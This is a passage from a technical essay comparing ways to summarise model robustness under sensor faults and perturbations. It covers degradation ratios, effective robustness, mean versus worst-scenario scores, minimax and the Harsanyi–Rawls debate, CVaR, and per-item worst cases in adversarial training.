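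The measures sometimes agree. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) checked several, including the relative drop in performance, and found similar trends with all of them. This suggests that the choice of measure may matter less for broad trends, but two measures can show the same trend and still rank a particular pair of models differently.

Points lost, the ratio of accuracies and the ratio of errors are also likely to rank two models the same way when their clean scores are close. In the robot-arm benchmark LIBERO-MOR, CogACT succeeds on 94.00% of clean tasks and 58.33% of disturbed ones, while AVA-VLA succeeds on 95.00% and 49.67%. CogACT does better on all three measures.

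### How a poor model can look robust

A weakness of degradation as a headline number is that a model can score well because it already performs badly without faults. A forecaster that ignores its inputs and always predicts the same value has a degradation of exactly 1, a perfect score, under every sensor fault.

The seasonal naive forecaster isn't quite that bad, but it shows the same problem on the Traffic dataset, where it repeats the last 24 hours for each of the next four days. It makes no use of the first 72 hours of the history, so a fault confined to those hours can't affect it. Windmann and colleagues compare it with PatchTST:

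| Traffic dataset | Clean error | Worst-scenario fault-time error | Increase | Worst-scenario degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.537 | 0.267 | 1.210 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 0.306 | 1.676 |

PatchTST's error under its worst fault is about half the naive forecaster's, and well below the naive forecaster's error on clean data. PatchTST is therefore the better choice for traffic forecasts whether or not the sensors are working, even though the naive forecaster is clearly more robust when measured by degradation. The worst fault adds a similar amount to each model's error, so most of the gap in degradation comes from dividing by PatchTST's smaller error on clean data. The absolute increase in error also favors the naive forecaster.

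A trained model can benefit in the same way. On the transformer dataset, a GRU, a type of recurrent neural network, has the best worst-scenario degradation, 1.064. Its clean error is 0.664, higher than the errors of four of the other six models during faults in their worst scenarios.

As a remedy, Windmann and colleagues publish worst-scenario degradation together with clean error and worst-scenario fault-time error. Any two of these determine the third, so this adds only one independent number to the headline figure, but that is enough to reveal the naive forecaster's high error. They use degradation to compare sensitivity to faults and prioritize fault-time error when judging how large a deployed model's errors will be. That division seems right, since a forecast's users are affected by the size of its errors, whatever the ratio.

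Each model's fault-time error comes from its own worst scenario, so one model's figure may describe stuck sensors and another's noise. An engineer choosing a model for a site where sensors mostly stick should compare the errors under that fault, which requires the results for each scenario. All three figures are also averages of squared errors, so they don't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few channels or in the later hours of the forecast.

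### Effective robustness

Another way to allow for clean performance is to compare a model's score under the disturbance with the score that models of the same clean accuracy normally get. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 image classifiers. Their test conditions included natural changes, such as new photographs collected to match the original test set.

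They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the changed images, but only because it started so far ahead. To separate the two effects, they fitted a line to 78 standard models (ones with no special robustness training) that predicts accuracy on the changed images from accuracy on the original ones. If $\beta(x)$ is the predicted accuracy for a model with clean accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of model $f$ is

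$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test set and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the changed one. Suppose the line predicted 70% for the first model in the example and 82% for the second. Their effective robustness would be +5 and −6 percentage points.

A poor model gets no automatic advantage here, because its score depends on other models of similar accuracy. But a training method can still raise $\rho$ while making a model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with what they call relative robustness, the plain change in accuracy on the changed images when a method turns model $f$ into $f'$:

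$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

The pairing mattered on one set of video frames, where networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 points.

The method works only as well as the line fits the data. The fit was almost perfect for the fresh photographs, where the line explained nearly all of the variation ($r^2$ = 1.00), but weaker for one set of video frames ($r^2$ = 0.83). For a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, the relationship bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues had to fit each side of that point separately.

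SensorFault-Bench has far less data to fit. Windmann and colleagues adapted effective robustness to forecasting by fitting a curve from clean error to mean fault-time error on each dataset:

$$\bar\beta(x) = e^{a} x^{b}$$

A model's score is the error the curve predicts for it minus its actual mean error during faults, so higher is better. The curve's two parameters, $a$ and $b$, are estimated from only seven models. These are the same models being evaluated, so each one pulls the curve toward its own error. Windmann and colleagues call the result fragile and don't use it as a main score.

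The Traffic data show how fragile the fit is. The naive forecaster's clean error is 1.270, while the other six models' errors lie between 0.453 and 0.726, so the naive forecaster largely determines the slope. With all seven models in the fit, the GRU has the highest effective robustness, at 0.045, and PatchTST scores −0.034. Refitting the curve to the published errors without the naive forecaster changes the exponent $b$ from 0.84 to 0.60. ModernTCN then leads with 0.040, and the GRU and PatchTST both score close to zero. With so few models, publishing the clean error beside the degradation is a safer way to account for clean performance.

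## Choosing the average, the worst scenario or something between

The tester now has one degradation per scenario for each model and needs a rule to combine them. Model A does slightly better than model B on the mean-scenario score (1.294 against 1.300), but much worse on the worst-scenario score (3.00 against 1.30). The right rule depends on how often each fault occurs, how serious the consequences of the errors are and who bears them.

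### How common the worst fault has to be

Suppose stuck sensors account for a share $q$ of the time that a system spends under any fault, and the seven milder faults account for the rest. Model A's expected degradation is then

$$1.05(1-q) + 3.00q = 1.05 + 1.95q$$

Model B's expected error is 1.30 whatever the mix of faults. The two models have equal expected error when $q$, the share of faulty operation due to stuck sensors, is $0.25/1.95$, or 12.8%. Model A has the lower expected error below that share and Model B above it.

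An equally weighted mean over eight scenarios gives each a weight of 12.5%, just under the break-even point. A tester who publishes this mean has assumed a fault frequency, probably without meaning to, and A's narrow win depends on that assumption. Adding a duplicate stuck-sensor scenario, as in the earlier example, raises the assumed frequency to two ninths, or 22%, and B wins.

The time without faults doesn't affect this comparison because A and B have the same clean error. Usually it does matter. If a system spends a share $\pi$ of its time under some fault, and a share $w_p$ of that faulty time under scenario $p$, the expected error of model $f$ is

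$$E_0(f)\left[(1-\pi) + \pi \sum_{p} w_p D_p(f)\right]$$

On the Traffic dataset of Windmann and colleagues, PatchTST has a lower clean error than ModernTCN (0.453 against 0.575) but a higher error during the fault in its worst scenario (0.759 against 0.728). If the same fault is the worst for both models, its severity varies as in the benchmark, and no other fault occurs, PatchTST has the lower expected error unless the fault is present more than about 80% of the time.

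A break-even point is often easier to use than an estimate of $q$, because the engineer choosing between A and B only needs a good reason to think $q$ is above or below 12.8%. The break-even share falls quickly as the worst fault gets worse. If stuck sensors multiplied A's error by 10 instead of 3, it would be 2.8%. If they multiplied the error by 100, it would be 0.25%, and few maintenance logs are good enough to rule out a share that small.

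### When the average is the better summary

An average predicts a user's losses if its weights match how often each fault occurs and those frequencies are stable. An operator with years of maintenance records for the same type of sensor may be able to estimate the frequencies, but a new type of sensor or a move to a wetter site can make those records useless.

The loss also has to be roughly proportional to the error, and a good forecast on one day has to make up for a bad one on another. The user has to run the model often enough, and under enough different faults, for the actual mix of faults to come close to the expected one.

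A large fleet can meet all these conditions. Suppose a grid operator has 800 identical transformers, with 100 under each of the eight faults. The operator's total error would be 1.294 times its clean level with model A and 1.300 times with model B. If only the total matters to the operator, A is slightly better, even though most of the extra error comes from 100 transformers.

When costs rise faster than the error, the tester can still use an average by averaging the costs instead of the degradations. Take the extra error as the cost, so that a degradation of 1.05 costs 0.05 and one of 1.30 costs 0.30. Suppose that any degradation above 2 also forces a shutdown, which brings the total cost to 20. With equal weights, A's average cost is (7 × 0.05 + 20)/8, or 2.54, against 0.30 for B. The break-even share of stuck sensors drops from 12.8% to 1.3%. So a serious failure isn't in itself a reason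 to switch to the maximum, provided someone can estimate its cost.

### When the worst scenario is the better summary

In the fleet example, model A's errors triple at the 100 sites with stuck sensors. If each site belongs to a different customer, no customer gets the fleet's average error. The 100 customers with stuck sensors would much rather have B, and the other 700 would slightly prefer A.

Persistent faults create this situation. Random noise may pass within an hour, but a stuck sensor stays stuck until someone repairs it, and its owner has a degradation of 3.00 until then. A user who will only ever meet one scenario, such as a factory whose sensors all have the same weakness, is in the same situation. But if the user knows which scenario it will be, the result for that scenario is a better guide than either the average or the worst-scenario score.

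The worst-scenario score is also the better summary when good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure. For example, one badly wrong ventilator forecast can harm a patient, and slightly better forecasts at other times don't undo that harm.

Sometimes nobody knows how often each fault occurs in deployment. SensorFault-Bench, for example, gives no such estimates for its scenarios. Windmann and colleagues chose the maximum so that a low average couldn't hide a severe failure in one scenario. They also warn that the scores can't be used to certify safety or determine operating limits.

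The maximum does offer one useful guarantee here. For any set of weights that add up to 1,

$$\sum_p w_p D_p(f) \le \max_p D_p(f)$$

so B's expected degradation is at most 1.30 under any mix of the eight faults. An average gives no such assurance to a user whose mix differs from the tester's.

The case for the maximum is even stronger when an attacker may cause the faults. An attacker, unlike a failing sensor, may try to pick the fault that will do a particular model the most harm. How often each fault occurs then depends on the model itself, and past records are a poor guide to it.

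### The argument in decision theory

Decision theorists have argued over averages and worst cases since at least the 1940s. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, studied how to choose a procedure without knowing which of several possible states of the world is true. A procedure's risk in a state is its expected loss there. In fault testing, the procedures are the models, the states are the fault scenarios, and the risk is the fault-time error.

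According to Wald, a statistician who knows the probabilities of the states should choose the option with the lowest average risk. Wald thought that these probabilities often don't exist or aren't known, and that it is then generally reasonable to choose the option whose largest risk is smallest. This rule is called minimax, or maximin when the outcomes are gains instead of losses, because the aim is then to make the smallest gain as large as possible. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* notes that Wald had already defined both rules in a 1939 paper, before the book.

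Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax choice has the lowest average risk for some set of probabilities. Wald called these probabilities least favorable because the lowest achievable average risk is highest under them. For A and B, the lowest achievable expected degradation rises with the share of stuck sensors until it reaches 1.30 at 12.8%, and then stays there. Every mix with at least 12.8% stuck sensors is therefore least favorable, and B is a best choice under all of them. An engineer who chooses B for its worst-scenario score is acting as if the share is at least 12.8%, which may be a modest assumption.

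### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known criticism of maximin is the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a reply to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asked which institutions people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He argued that they would use maximin and so judge a society by its worst-off member.

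Harsanyi's main example is a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job in New York and death in a plane crash on the way to Chicago. It therefore requires choosing the New York job, however safe the flight is and however good the Chicago job is, and it would also rule out ever crossing a street.

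Harsanyi calls this a failure of continuity, because behavior depends entirely on an unlikely event no matter how unlikely it is. The same thing happens with model A. If stuck sensors make up one hour in 10,000 of faulty operation, A's expected degradation is 1.0502, but its worst-scenario score is still 3.00. If the tester learns that the fault can't happen and removes it, the score drops straight to 1.05.

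A related complaint is that maximin gives the worst case absolute priority. Harsanyi imagines two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the cancer patient would get the drug because they are worse off. Something similar could happen if developers tuned models to the worst-scenario score. Suppose an update lowers A's degradation with stuck sensors from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises it from 1.05 to 2.90 under each of the other seven faults. The worst-scenario score improves slightly, but the mean worsens from 1.294 to 2.906.

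Harsanyi thinks people cannot avoid guessing at probabilities by using maximin. A person might be offered a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Their choice shows which result they treat as at least 50% likely, even if they never thought of a number. On this view, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one.

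A worst-scenario score for a single model can fairly be described as treating that model's worst fault as certain. This is odder across a leaderboard, where noise may be treated as certain for one model and a stuck sensor for another. But choosing B over A doesn't require anything near certainty, as the 12.8% threshold shows.

One of Rawls's two replies that bear on fault testing was that probabilities need some basis in evidence. Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepted equal probabilities as reasonable if people in complete ignorance use probabilities at all, but objected to their using any. This seems to me the stronger reply for a benchmark, because the 12.5% given to each scenario in the mean-scenario score comes from the number of scenarios the designer listed, not from observing sensors.

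The other reply, in a 1974 paper, was that maximin is a "macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples work at any scale, since a country must also divide medical resources between those who would benefit most and those who are most ill. Scale does matter in fault testing, but it has the opposite effect. A large fleet is a reason to use the average, while a single user with a single fault is a reason to use the maximum.

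Moehler (2018) concludes that neither side wins outright, because the choice of rule depends on moral ideals that need their own justification. Benchmark designers face a more practical version of this problem, because they have to decide whom the score is meant to protect before they can defend a rule.

Harsanyi's objection is convincing where there is good evidence that the worst fault is rare. It is weaker against a benchmark that includes only recurring faults, as SensorFault-Bench does, although a fault can recur and still be uncommon. Even Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation in some practical work, such as setting income tax rates, because it needs less detailed information about how much people value money. The worst-scenario score has a similar advantage, since it can be calculated without knowing how often each fault occurs.

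### Minimax regret

*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities. The first, which goes back to Laplace, treats all outcomes as equally likely and corresponds to the mean-scenario score. The others are Wald's maximin, Savage's minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion. Harsanyi cites *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), by the statistician Leonard Savage, as a source for the maximin family of rules.

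Regret is the gap between a model's result in a scenario and the best result that any available model achieves there:

$$\text{regret}_p(f) = D_p(f) - \min_g D_p(g)$$

The minimax regret rule picks the model whose largest regret is smallest. Model A's largest regret is 1.70, with stuck sensors, and model B's is 0.25, under each of the other faults, so the rule picks B. If the models have different clean errors, the regret calculation should use their errors under faults instead of their degradations.

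This rule works well when a fault ruins every model. In the earlier example, both models had a degradation of 6.00 in a ninth scenario where all sensors read zero, which made their worst-scenario scores equal. Their regret in that scenario is zero, so their largest regrets stay at 1.70 for A and 0.25 for B. If the degradations had been 5.9 for A and 6.1 for B, A would have the better worst-scenario score, but B would still be chosen on regret.

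Rawls's tie-breaker, which compares the second-worst scores when the worst are equal, would also choose B if both had a worst score of 6.00. It wouldn't apply if their worst scores were 5.9 and 6.1.

Regret has a serious drawback for a leaderboard, which is that a model's score depends on which other models are present. Take two scenarios and three invented models:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret, all three |
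|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Model Y | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model Z | 3.0 | 1.0 | – | 2.0 |

Model X ranks above model Y until model Z is added, and then Y ranks above X, even though Z comes last. An engineer choosing from a fixed shortlist can accept this reversal, but it is harder to accept in a public benchmark that keeps adding models.

Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of a model's best and worst results and ignores the rest. For A and B, the preferred model changes from A to B when the weight on the worst result exceeds 12.8%. This is the same threshold as before because A has only two distinct degradations. Most models do well under at least one mild fault, so the best result usually adds little information.

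### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Several rules give bad scenarios extra weight without ignoring the others. In the table, $n$ is the number of scenarios, $D_{(1)}$ is a model's largest degradation, $D_{(2)}$ is its second largest, and so on. Lower scores are better for every rule except the product.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-scenario score | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_p D_p$ | 1.294 | 1.300 | A |
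| Weighted mean, stuck sensor 5% | $\sum_p w_p D_p$ | 1.15 | 1.30 | A |
| Weighted mean, stuck sensor 20% | $\sum_p w_p D_p$ | 1.44 | 1.30 | B |
| Mean of the worst $k$, with $k=2$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{(i)}$ | 2.025 | 1.30 | B |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 20% | Given below | 2.27 | 1.30 | B |
| Power mean, $r=2$ | $\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_p D_p^r\right)^{1/r}$ | 1.45 | 1.30 | B |
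| Product of reciprocals | $\prod_p 1/D_p$ | 0.237 | 0.123 | A |
| Pass mark of 2 in every scenario | $D_p \le 2$ for all $p$ | Fail | Pass | B |
| Worst-scenario score | $\max_p D_p$ | 3.00 | 1.30 | B |

**The weighted mean** is the expected degradation if the weights are the real fault frequencies. If the weights are made up, it is no better justified than the plain mean and gives the tester more ways to favor a model.

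**The mean of the worst $k$** is easy to explain and still counts more than one weakness. For model A it falls from 3.00 at $k=1$ to 2.025 at $k=2$, 1.54 at $k=4$ and 1.33 at $k=7$. B wins for every $k$ up to 7 because the stuck sensor's weight, $1/k$, is above the 12.8% break-even point. A wins only at $k=8$, when the rule becomes the ordinary mean.

**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, comes from finance. It is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, here the worst share of faulty operation. If scenario $p$ occurs with frequency $w_p$, the formula is

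$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \max_{v} \sum_p v_p D_p(f), \qquad 0 \le v_p \le \frac{w_p}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_p v_p = 1$$

The weights $v_p$ go to the worst scenarios first, and no scenario can get more than $1/\alpha$ times its real frequency. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the mean weighted by real frequency, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the maximum over the faults that can occur. With eight equally frequent scenarios and $\alpha = 25\%$, it is the mean of the worst two.

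CVaR largely answers Harsanyi's continuity objection, because a rare fault loses influence as it gets rarer. At $\alpha = 10\%$, model A scores 2.025 if stuck sensors make up 5% of faulty operation but 1.245 if they make up 1%, which is better than B's 1.30. The two models tie when the share is 12.8% of $\alpha$, or about 1.3%. But CVaR needs estimates of the fault frequencies, and without them a small $\alpha$ adds nothing to the maximum. With eight equally weighted scenarios, the worst 10% lies entirely within the worst scenario, so the score is that scenario's 3.00.

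In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) study how to collect data for decisions such as choosing a patient's treatment when some of the patient's measurements may be off. For each test case, they generate many disturbed versions and record the average outcome, the worst outcome and the average of the worst 10% (CVaR). They then average each measure over the test cases, so the worst outcomes are picked within each test case and not by comparing whole scenarios. In their main synthetic test, with 5,000 disturbed samples, their method beat the five alternatives on all three measures. The choice of measure therefore didn't affect which method won, and readers can see this because the paper reports all three.

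**The power mean** raises each degradation to a power $r$ before averaging, which makes large values count for more. It equals the mean at $r=1$ and approaches the maximum as $r$ grows. For model A it is 1.45 at $r=2$, 1.83 at $r=4$ and 2.44 at $r=10$. B overtakes A at about $r=1.05$. But $r$ has no obvious practical meaning, so it is hard to defend one value over another.

**A pass mark for every scenario** is the same as a limit on the worst-scenario score if all scenarios have the same limit. It is more useful when the limits differ. Suppose a site has backup sensors and can tolerate a degradation of 4 from a stuck sensor, but allows only 1.2 under the other faults. Model A now passes, and B fails because its 1.30 is over the limit in seven scenarios. The tester can turn this into a score by taking the largest value of $D_p/t_p$, where $t_p$ is the limit for scenario $p$. The score is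 0.875 for A and 1.083 for B, and any score above 1 is a failure.

Engineers who design digital circuits have a similar compromise between worst-case and average measures. Frehse, Fey and Drechsler, in *A Better-Than-Worst-Case Robustness Measure*, consider what happens when a component of a circuit briefly produces the wrong bit. Worst-case analysis counts the component as vulnerable if even one input to the circuit lets the error through undetected. Their measure instead counts how many inputs do so, up to a cap, which is a share $\lambda$ of all possible inputs. If $\psi(g)$ inputs expose an error in component $g$, out of $\Psi$ possible inputs, the component's score is

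$$r(g,\lambda) = 1 - \frac{\min\{\psi(g),\, \lceil\lambda\Psi\rceil\}}{\lceil\lambda\Psi\rceil}$$

and the circuit's score is the average over components. In their example, a circuit has five components and 16 possible inputs. Three components are safe, one is exposed by two inputs, and one by all 16. Worst-case analysis treats the last two alike and gives the circuit 60%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the component exposed by two inputs scores 0.75 and the circuit scores 75%. With $\lambda = 1$, every input counts and the circuit scores 77.5%.

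On real benchmark circuits the difference was sometimes large and sometimes zero. One circuit went from 63% to 81% because only 14 of its 70 vulnerable components reached the cap. Another stayed at 41% because all 285 of its vulnerable components reached it. Frehse and colleagues used the cap because finding every input that exposes an error takes too much computing time.

All these rules except the plain weighted mean have a setting, such as $k$, $\alpha$, $r$ or a pass mark. As with the scenario set, the tester should choose it before seeing the results. B wins for any $k$ from 1 to 7 but A wins at $k = 8$, so a tester who had seen the results and wanted A to win could choose 8.

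### Multiplying the scores

The product has a specific history in sensor-fault testing. In their 2025 paper, Windmann and colleagues measured relative performance, which is the clean error divided by the fault-time error. They calculated it for each test window, averaged it over windows and severities to get a score $R_d$ for each type of disturbance $d$, and multiplied the scores:

$$R = \prod_{d} R_d$$

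A score of 1 means no harm, and 0 means complete failure. Part of their reason was that a mean can dilute a complete failure.

The reciprocals of A's and B's degradations can reasonably stand in for these scores. A has seven factors of 0.952 and one of 0.333, so its product is 0.237. B has eight factors of 0.769, for a product of 0.123. A therefore scores much higher despite its tripled error, because B's moderate losses compound over eight scenarios.

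How bad would A's stuck-sensor result have to be before each rule switched to B?

| Rule | Switches to B when A's stuck-sensor degradation exceeds |
|---|---|
| Worst-scenario score | 1.30 |
| Mean of degradations | 3.05 |
| Product of reciprocals | 5.80 |
| Mean of reciprocals | Never |

The last row supports the concern about dilution. Relative performance can't go below 0, so a total failure in one of eight scenarios lowers the mean by at most an eighth. Even if stuck sensors made both A and B useless, A would score 0.833 on this measure and B would score 0.769. The product fixes this problem because a factor of 0 makes the score 0.

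But a very bad scenario affects the product less than it affects a plain mean of degradations, which has no upper limit. Ranking models by the product is the same as ranking them by the geometric mean of their degradations, which is never above the ordinary mean. A single failure lowers the product severely only if its factor is close to zero, and averaging over severities makes that less likely. For example, if a fault has no effect in the lower half of the severity range and ruins the forecasts in the upper half, its factor is about 0.5.

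The product also depends on the number of scenarios. Eight factors of 0.95 give 0.66, and ten give 0.60. The 2025 framework has ten disturbances, two of which apply only to sensors with discrete states, so datasets without such sensors presumably have fewer factors and score higher at the same level of robustness. Taking the $n$th root of a product of $n$ factors would remove this effect.

The results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Windmann and colleagues tested nine models on six datasets. On average, a linear model called DLinear had both the lowest clean test error (0.259) and the lowest robustness score (0.275). An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had the highest robustness score (0.641), with a clean error of 0.502. A product of 0.275 could come from ten factors of about 0.88, or from nine perfect factors and one of 0.275. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases,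 although they are very different for someone choosing a forecaster. The scores also varied a lot between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for the LSTM.

The later SensorFault-Bench, by Windmann, one of the same colleagues and new collaborators, uses the maximum instead of the product. The maximum seems better suited to a benchmark meant to reveal severe failures, although it loses the product's sensitivity to moderate harm in several scenarios.

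### Publishing two figures, or keeping one apart

A benchmark doesn't have to choose only one rule. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, introduce AURORA, a tool that attacks classifiers working on tables of data and reports both an average and a worst-case score. Each score runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{\text{targeted success} + \text{changed predictions} + \text{relative accuracy loss}}{3}$$

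All three terms are percentages. Targeted success is how often an attack forces the wrong answer the attacker wants. The tool discounts both targeted success and the share of changed predictions when an attack produces unrealistic data. The average score uses the mean over all attack methods, while the worst-case score uses the most effective method for each type of attack.

Silva and colleagues tested a classifier that detects network intrusions and is 99.3% accurate on the clean sample. Its average score was 65, which the tool labels "robust", and its worst-case score was 13, or "not robust". The gap comes from large differences between the attacks. The strongest cut accuracy to 11.3%, while another changed no predictions. If the scores are recalculated from the published results without the attack that changed no predictions, the average falls to about 54, or "moderately robust", and the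 worst-case score stays at 13.

For a system that detects intruders, 13 is the more relevant figure, because an attacker has no reason to use a method that doesn't work. Silva and colleagues likewise recommend the worst-case score for high-risk uses and the average for a general picture. Reporting both takes almost no extra work once the tests have run, and a large gap between them is a reason for readers to look at the separate results. The benchmark's designers still have to specify which figure decides the ranking.

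Some failures shouldn't be combined with others in a single score. Wald suggested in 1950 that when errors are of completely different kinds, such as loss of life and loss of money, it may be desirable to put a separate limit on the probability of one kind. The statistician then looks for the best procedure within that limit. This avoids having to decide how much money a life is worth, although setting the limit is also hard.

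The reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues work in a similar way, since they keep safety out of the overall average. The separate safety score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

where a violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of tasks gets 0.99. If its scores for consistency, predictability and robustness were 0.80 each, adding safety to the average would raise the total from 0.80 to 0.85, so a dangerous agent would look better for having its safety counted.

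Keeping safety separate solves that problem but leaves another, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. A limit on this score would not distinguish between the two agents, but a separate limit on the most severe violations would.

### Which rule to use

The table matches common situations to rules and shows what each would mean for models A and B.

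| Situation | Rule | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Good records of stable fault frequencies, losses that add up, many uses | Weighted mean with the recorded frequencies | A if stuck sensors are under 12.8% of faulty operation, otherwise B |
| Losses add up, and there is a reason to think the faults are about equally common | Mean-scenario score | A, by a margin too small to rely on |
| Unknown frequencies, and the worst fault could plausibly be common | Worst-scenario score | B |
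| Faults that last until repair, or users who each meet one unknown fault | Worst-scenario score | B |
| An attacker can choose the fault | Worst-scenario score | B |
| Roughly known frequencies, with most concern about bad periods | CVaR, with $\alpha$ fixed in advance | B if stuck sensors are above $\alpha$ × 12.8% |
| Unknown frequencies, and several weaknesses matter | Mean of the worst $k$, with $k$ fixed in advance | B for any $k$ up to 7 |
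| A known tolerance for each fault | A pass mark for each scenario, then the mean among models that pass | B if the limit is 2 everywhere |
| A fixed shortlist and a fault that ruins every model | Minimax regret | B |
| A failure that nobody can price against ordinary errors | A separate limit on that failure, outside any average | B if a tripled error counts as such a failure |

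## Worst scenario overall or worst case for each test item

A tester can compute a worst case in two ways. For the worst-scenario score, the tester averages over the test items in each scenario and reports the worst average. For the per-item worst case, the tester finds the worst result for each item across the scenarios and averages those results. Authors call both "worst-case", although they can differ by tens of percentage points on the same data.

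### How the scores are ordered

The difference is easiest to see when a model simply passes or fails each item. Let $a_{i,p}$ be 1 if the model passes item $i$ under scenario $p$ and 0 if it fails. With $N$ items, the accuracy under scenario $p$ is $A_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{i,p}$, and the three scores are

$$A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p} A_p \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{p} A_p \qquad A_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_{p} a_{i,p}$$

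Higher is better here, so the worst scenario is the one with the lowest accuracy. The order of the scores is always $A_{\text{item}} \le A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{mean}}$, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any scenario $q$, $\min_p a_{i,p} \le a_{i,q}$ on every item, so averaging over items gives $A_{\text{item}} \le A_q$, including when $q$ is the worst scenario.
2. The smallest of several accuracies can't be above their average, so $A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{mean}}$.

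With errors instead of accuracies, the minimum becomes a maximum and both inequalities turn round.

Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 items under each of three scenarios.

| Items failed | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean | Worst scenario | Per-item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| The same | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

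The mean and the worst-scenario score are 90% in both rows because neither depends on which items fail. The per-item score does, and it is lower than the worst-scenario score by the share of items that the model passes under its worst scenario but fails under another. There are 20 such items in the first row and none in the second.

A reader therefore can't work out the per-item score from a table of results by scenario. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of language models on altered prompts, publishes such a table. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 73.97% on the unaltered questions, and between 64.65% (with typos) and 70.42% (with split words) under six changes to the wording. The worst-scenario score over the six is 64.65% and the mean is 68.44%. The per-item score could be anything from 0 to 64.65%, since the six failure rates add up to more than 100% and the failures could together cover every question.

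### Attacks of several kinds

Researchers who study adversarial attacks had to face this choice early. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested image classifiers against several types of change. These included a tiny adjustment to every pixel, larger adjustments with a limit on their total size, and small rotations and shifts. Let $S_k$ be the set of allowed changes of type $k$, and let $R(f;S)$ be the share of images for which at least one change in $S$ makes classifier $f$ wrong. They defined two error rates:

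$$R^{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R(f;S_k) \qquad\qquad R^{\text{max}}(f) = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

For $R^{\text{max}}$, the attacker can use a different type of change on each image, so $R^{\text{max}}$ is the per-item worst case written as an error rate. $R^{\text{avg}}$ also includes a per-item worst case, because the attacker still picks the most harmful change of the given type for each image. Tramèr and Boneh thought that the average showed the trade-offs between types most clearly, but that the maximum was more natural for security.

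Their results also show how much the failures overlap. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one classifier got 89.6% of images right under attack by small pixel changes and 85.6% under rotations and shifts. It got 83.8% of images right whichever attack was used, close to the maximum possible of 85.6%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, that figure would be about 76.7%.

The share of images that resist only one of two types of attack is twice the gap between the average accuracy and the per-item accuracy. For this classifier the share was 7.6%. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, it was 6.0% for a classifier attacked with two kinds of pixel change and 13.4% for one attacked with pixel changes and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that most images resist either every type of attack or none, and suggested that some images are inherently easier to classify robustly.

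By contrast, a classifier trained only against small pixel changes kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack but only 18.8% under the other kind of pixel change. Its average accuracy was 44.9%, and its per-item accuracy was 16.4%. When a single scenario causes most of the errors, as it does here, the worst-scenario and per-item scores are nearly equal and the average is misleading.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also counted an image as correct only if the classifier resisted every attack on it. They compared three ways of training a classifier to resist three types of pixel change. Tramèr and Boneh's AVG trains on attacks of all types, and their MAX trains on the strongest attack for each image. The new method, MSD, builds one attack in steps, choosing the most harmful type of change at each. The means below are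 calculated from the published accuracies for each type.

| Data and training | Mean over types | Worst type | Per-item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, MSD | 55.1% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR10, AVG | 53.8% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR10, MAX | 48.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, MSD | 65.2% | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, MAX | 55.2% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, AVG | 54.8% | 39.2% | 34.9% |

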